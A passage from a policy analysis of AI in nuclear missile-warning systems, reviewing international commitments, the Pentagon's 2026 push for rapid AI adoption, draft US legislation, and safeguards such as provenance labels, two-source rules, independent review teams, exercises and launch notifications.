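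The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, comes closer to covering the daily work of a warning center. Its clause on automation bias, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, applies to anyone who uses military AI, so it should cover an officer whose software sorts missile tracks. But the clause relies on training, which only partly reduced automation bias in Skitka's experiment. A May 2025 draft from UN talks on autonomous weapons calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" the bias, but those talks are about weapons, which don't include warning satellites.

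The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) has the widest coverage. The Assembly demanded human control over all nuclear command, control and communications, which includes warning under the American definition. It also expressed concern about automation bias, but described it as affecting "training data and algorithmic design", while the bigger problem in a warning center is an operator who stops checking the system's output.

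General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments, and every nuclear-armed state either opposed this one or abstained (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*). The vote was 118 in favor, nine against and 44 abstentions, with the United States, Russia, Britain and France among those against. Britain and France voted against a text that cites their own 2022 promise. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States objected to a companion resolution on military AI in general because it risked "creating a global governance regime", but he gives no separate American explanation for the nuclear vote.

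There has been little progress since. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). At a meeting in early December, 75 countries that support the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for full human control and warned about AI in nuclear command, but all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026). SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) found that governments also lack a shared understanding of terms such as "human-in-the-loop" and "meaningful human control".

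### The Pentagon's push for speed

On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary ordered the US military to adopt AI much faster. His strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration now calls the Defense Department, says that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It calls for the military to have new commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. The memo lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" and sets up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

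The memo does not mention nuclear weapons or missile warning, although it has a classified annex. No public evidence shows that the board has waived a rule for warning systems, and the administration restated the human-in-the-loop policy four months later. The board would probably not overrule a president's nuclear policy, but it might waive a testing requirement for software that feeds a warning center. Section 1638 contains no testing standard that would prevent such a waiver.

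Thirty days is a short time to measure a model's error rate. If a new model handled a month's worth of potential missile events, about 6,500, without a mistake, engineers could be 95 percent confident only that its error rate was below about 1 in 2,200. The earlier launch example required a rate of 1 in 270,000. Engineers could do much better by replaying years of stored signals, which might take only days, so the deadline doesn't rule out serious testing, though it does make testing easier to skip. The deadline also applies to commercial models, such as those behind chatbots, not to specialized software that classifies missile tracks.

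Some lawmakers want to write more of the safeguards into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also require military AI in general to have human supervision, a way to switch to manual control, and tests against opponents who adapt. The Pentagon has proposed a two-thirds budget cut for the office that would do this testing. The draft would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

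None of this was law by mid-November. The House passed its own version in July, when the Senate had not yet begun debate, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future after the elections as uncertain.

By contrast, an earlier Senate draft of the FY 2026 NDAA would have required the Pentagon to speed up an AI platform that fuses data for early warning. GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* reports that negotiators dropped the requirement.

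### Labels and stated uncertainty

The simplest proposal is to label every claim with the sensor, model or document that produced it. The closest enacted rule is Section 6602 of the defense act for fiscal 2026. According to *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by ARI, an advocacy group that worked on the act, the section requires intelligence agencies to document the limitations and data provenance of their AI systems. That helps a buyer judge a system, but it doesn't show a commander which sentence in a report came from a chatbot. The Senate committee's draft comes closer, since it would require records of the data and logic behind target selection, but it still concerns weapons.

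A label on each claim would have shown that the chatbot was guessing about the Chinese ship's cargo. A "simulation" tag might also have stopped the Soviet alarm of 1978 and the American one of November 1979, if it had stayed attached to the data.

Labels take almost no time to read, but they can reveal secrets. If a label identifies an intercepted message, everyone who reads the report learns that the interception was possible. Code numbers would solve most of this problem, since an officer needs to know only whether two reports share a source. A harder problem is that the fault that puts test data on a live display may also remove its label. Treating unlabeled data as unverified would guard against this, but a failure in the labeling software would then cast doubt on warnings of a real attack. The system should therefore still display unlabeled data.

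Russia has opposed using terms such as "traceability" in international agreements because international law does not define them. Its opposition could block a treaty on labels, but Russia could still label its own warning data.

Labels do not show how likely the claim is to be true. Agahi warns that AI assessments could influence decisions without accounting for uncertainty. The classic case is the Thule radar's 99.9 percent figure in 1960. A better display would have shown how closely the echoes matched an attack pattern separately from the chance that an attack was under way.

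Critics can fairly reply that nobody can calibrate the probability of an attack, and that a president may take a precise figure too seriously. Warning centers could avoid false precision by giving a number for the probability of a launch, which they can check against past launches, and reporting the probability of an attack as an explicit human judgment. Both would take seconds to read. The error rates would have to stay secret, because an enemy could use them to work out which signals crews tend to dismiss.

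### Two sources and two teams

None of the commitments in the table requires two sources before a particular action. The American requirement for dual phenomenology governs when officers treat an attack as confirmed, but it doesn't legally prevent a president from ordering a launch on less evidence. Turner's 1969 study proposed stricter standards of evidence for more dangerous responses, and a two-source minimum would turn that idea into a rule.

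In October 1979 the Pentagon duty officer followed such a rule on his own judgment when he declined to escalate a report from one radar. A written minimum would have applied whoever was on duty. It would also have helped in 1983, when only satellites reported an attack. The drawback is delay, which matters most for a missile from a nearby submarine, because waiting for a second kind of sensor would use up nearly all the available time.

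Another proposal would keep the people who assess a warning apart from those who plan the response. It resembles Blum and Paté-Cornell's idea of a second team that challenges claims of near-certainty. The American system already partly separates these jobs, because NORAD assesses the threat and STRATCOM commands the nuclear forces. In Blair's timeline, however, STRATCOM's commander briefs the president on both the threat and the options. On the Vincennes, too, the captain who decided to fire relied on an adviser in the same room who had not checked the altitude.

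A second team can help only if it is on the call. Advisers sometimes miss it, and the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* reports that at times none joined, which left the president alone with the head of STRATCOM. A team on permanent watch would avoid this problem, but it would require more staff and give more people access to secrets.

Even then, a second team may add as little as the second crew member did in Skitka's experiment. It would add more if it saw the raw sensor data before hearing the first team's conclusion.

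### Exercises, incident records and fail-safe reviews

An article in War on the Rocks recommended unannounced exercises so that crews get used to surprise. Planners could also include false data in some of these exercises, including confident but wrong AI assessments. The Pentagon's strategy gives them an opportunity to do so, because exercises that make no meaningful use of AI now face a funding review. Such exercises might have prepared the Gettysburg's crew for identification equipment that kept failing.

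Such exercises take up crews' time, and they should be run on equipment with no connection to the warning system. They could also teach crews that every alarm is false. Planners can counter this by making some of the simulated alarms correct, so that crews who dismiss every alarm sometimes fail the exercise.

Both defense bills would require the military to keep records of AI failures, and the Senate committee's version includes near misses. Such records might have led NORAD to investigate the minor chip fault of 28 May 1980 before bomber crews started their engines on 3 June. But people may not report errors that could hurt their careers or reveal a secret vulnerability. A classified record that only investigators can search would reduce the worry about secrecy more than the worry about careers.

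Fail-safe reviews are the broadest proposal. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, defines them as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews of how to prevent accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized nuclear use. Isabelle Williams, who wrote the paper, wants every nuclear-armed country to conduct reviews that take account of AI. She argues that keeping a human in the loop is not enough, because AI can shape how leaders interpret warnings long before they decide anything, and can speed events up so much that leaders have to rely on it.

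Outside reviewers before 1979 might well have questioned why NORAD tested software on its live computers, or why its test message looked like an attack warning. Odom urged a similar outside review after the June 1980 alarms.

Reviewers would need access to some of a country's most closely guarded secrets, so it would be hard for them to be truly independent. Reviews are also slow, and if the software changed every month, a year-long review could be out of date before it was finished. Williams herself doubts that older assumptions still hold, including the one that engineers can adequately test a system before it enters service. But some of the most useful questions are about the design around the model, such as which command posts depend on it and what officers can still see if it fails. Those answers change less often, and a government could require a new check whenever they do.

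### Launch notices and hotlines

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, and to include the launch and impact areas. Such a notice would probably have prevented the alarm over the Kuril Islands launches of March 1980. Notices need to go straight into the warning center, where software can match them to detections, because Norway's 1995 notice of a rocket launch did not reach Russia's radar operators.

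Announcing a missile test gives other countries time to watch it, and announcing a submarine launch reveals roughly where the submarine will be. An attacker could also send a notice as cover, but this would work only if the attack resembled the announced test, because a notice of one missile bound for Kamchatka would not explain 200 heading for North America.

Hotlines can help with accidental launches, such as India's in 2022. A call proves little by itself, since an attacker would also claim the launch was an accident. It becomes useful when the caller gives details the other side can check, such as the missile's route and the absence of other launches.

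The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review offered China talks on crisis communications and information sharing, but described China as reluctant. In 2024 Biden and Xi agreed to continue military communications, including contacts between regional commanders. These contacts could help in a slow crisis, but an officer with ten minutes to assess a warning needs a line that someone on the other side will answer at once.

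### Could strict rules hide a real attack?

Opponents of strict rules have a good case, especially against a two-source minimum. Suppose satellites and radars each detect 99 of 100 attacks, independently. A rule requiring both to detect an attack would still confirm 98. But an enemy who knows the rule has a reason to destroy the radars first. If it did so in half of its attacks, the rule would confirm only 49 of 100, because leaders could not get a radar report in the other half.

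Officers could count the loss of the radars as evidence. In the crisis example, an alert had raised the probability of an attack to 58 percent. If an unexplained outage is ten times as likely during an attack as at other times, the probability rises to 93 percent, and if it is 50 times as likely, to almost 99 percent. A leader who needs to be more than 99 percent sure before launching would wait in either case, so the rule would not change the decision. A country that expects to lose most of its forces in a first strike may have a much lower threshold, and the rule would then prevent a launch that the country's leaders thought justified.

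Such a country may not accept the rule at all. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that every nuclear power would keep its promises of human control. They think automated decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet Perimeter system as a precedent.

Rules can also make officers too doubtful of automated warnings. Kahn and colleagues note that international texts concentrate on automation bias, although rejecting good automated advice can do just as much harm. They cite research in which people blamed harmful action more than equally harmful inaction. An officer trained only to distrust software might dismiss a correct warning, as the officers at Pearl Harbor dismissed the radar report. Training and exercises that penalize both mistakes would be better than dropping the rules.

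Missile defense leaves even less time. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told senators in May 2026 that the department's directive on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. One of his examples was a planned space-based interceptor that might hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. Ground radars would not yet have detected the missile, so a rule that required them to confirm the launch would make the interceptor useless.

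Mistakenly intercepting a missile is far less serious than mistakenly launching a nuclear weapon, which is a good reason to allow interception on weaker evidence. But the target could be a space rocket with a crew on board, or a missile on a routine test whose owner might take the interception as the start of a war. Promises about nuclear use would not cover the decision to intercept, because the interceptor is not a nuclear weapon. The main rule that would apply is the directive Michael wants to change.
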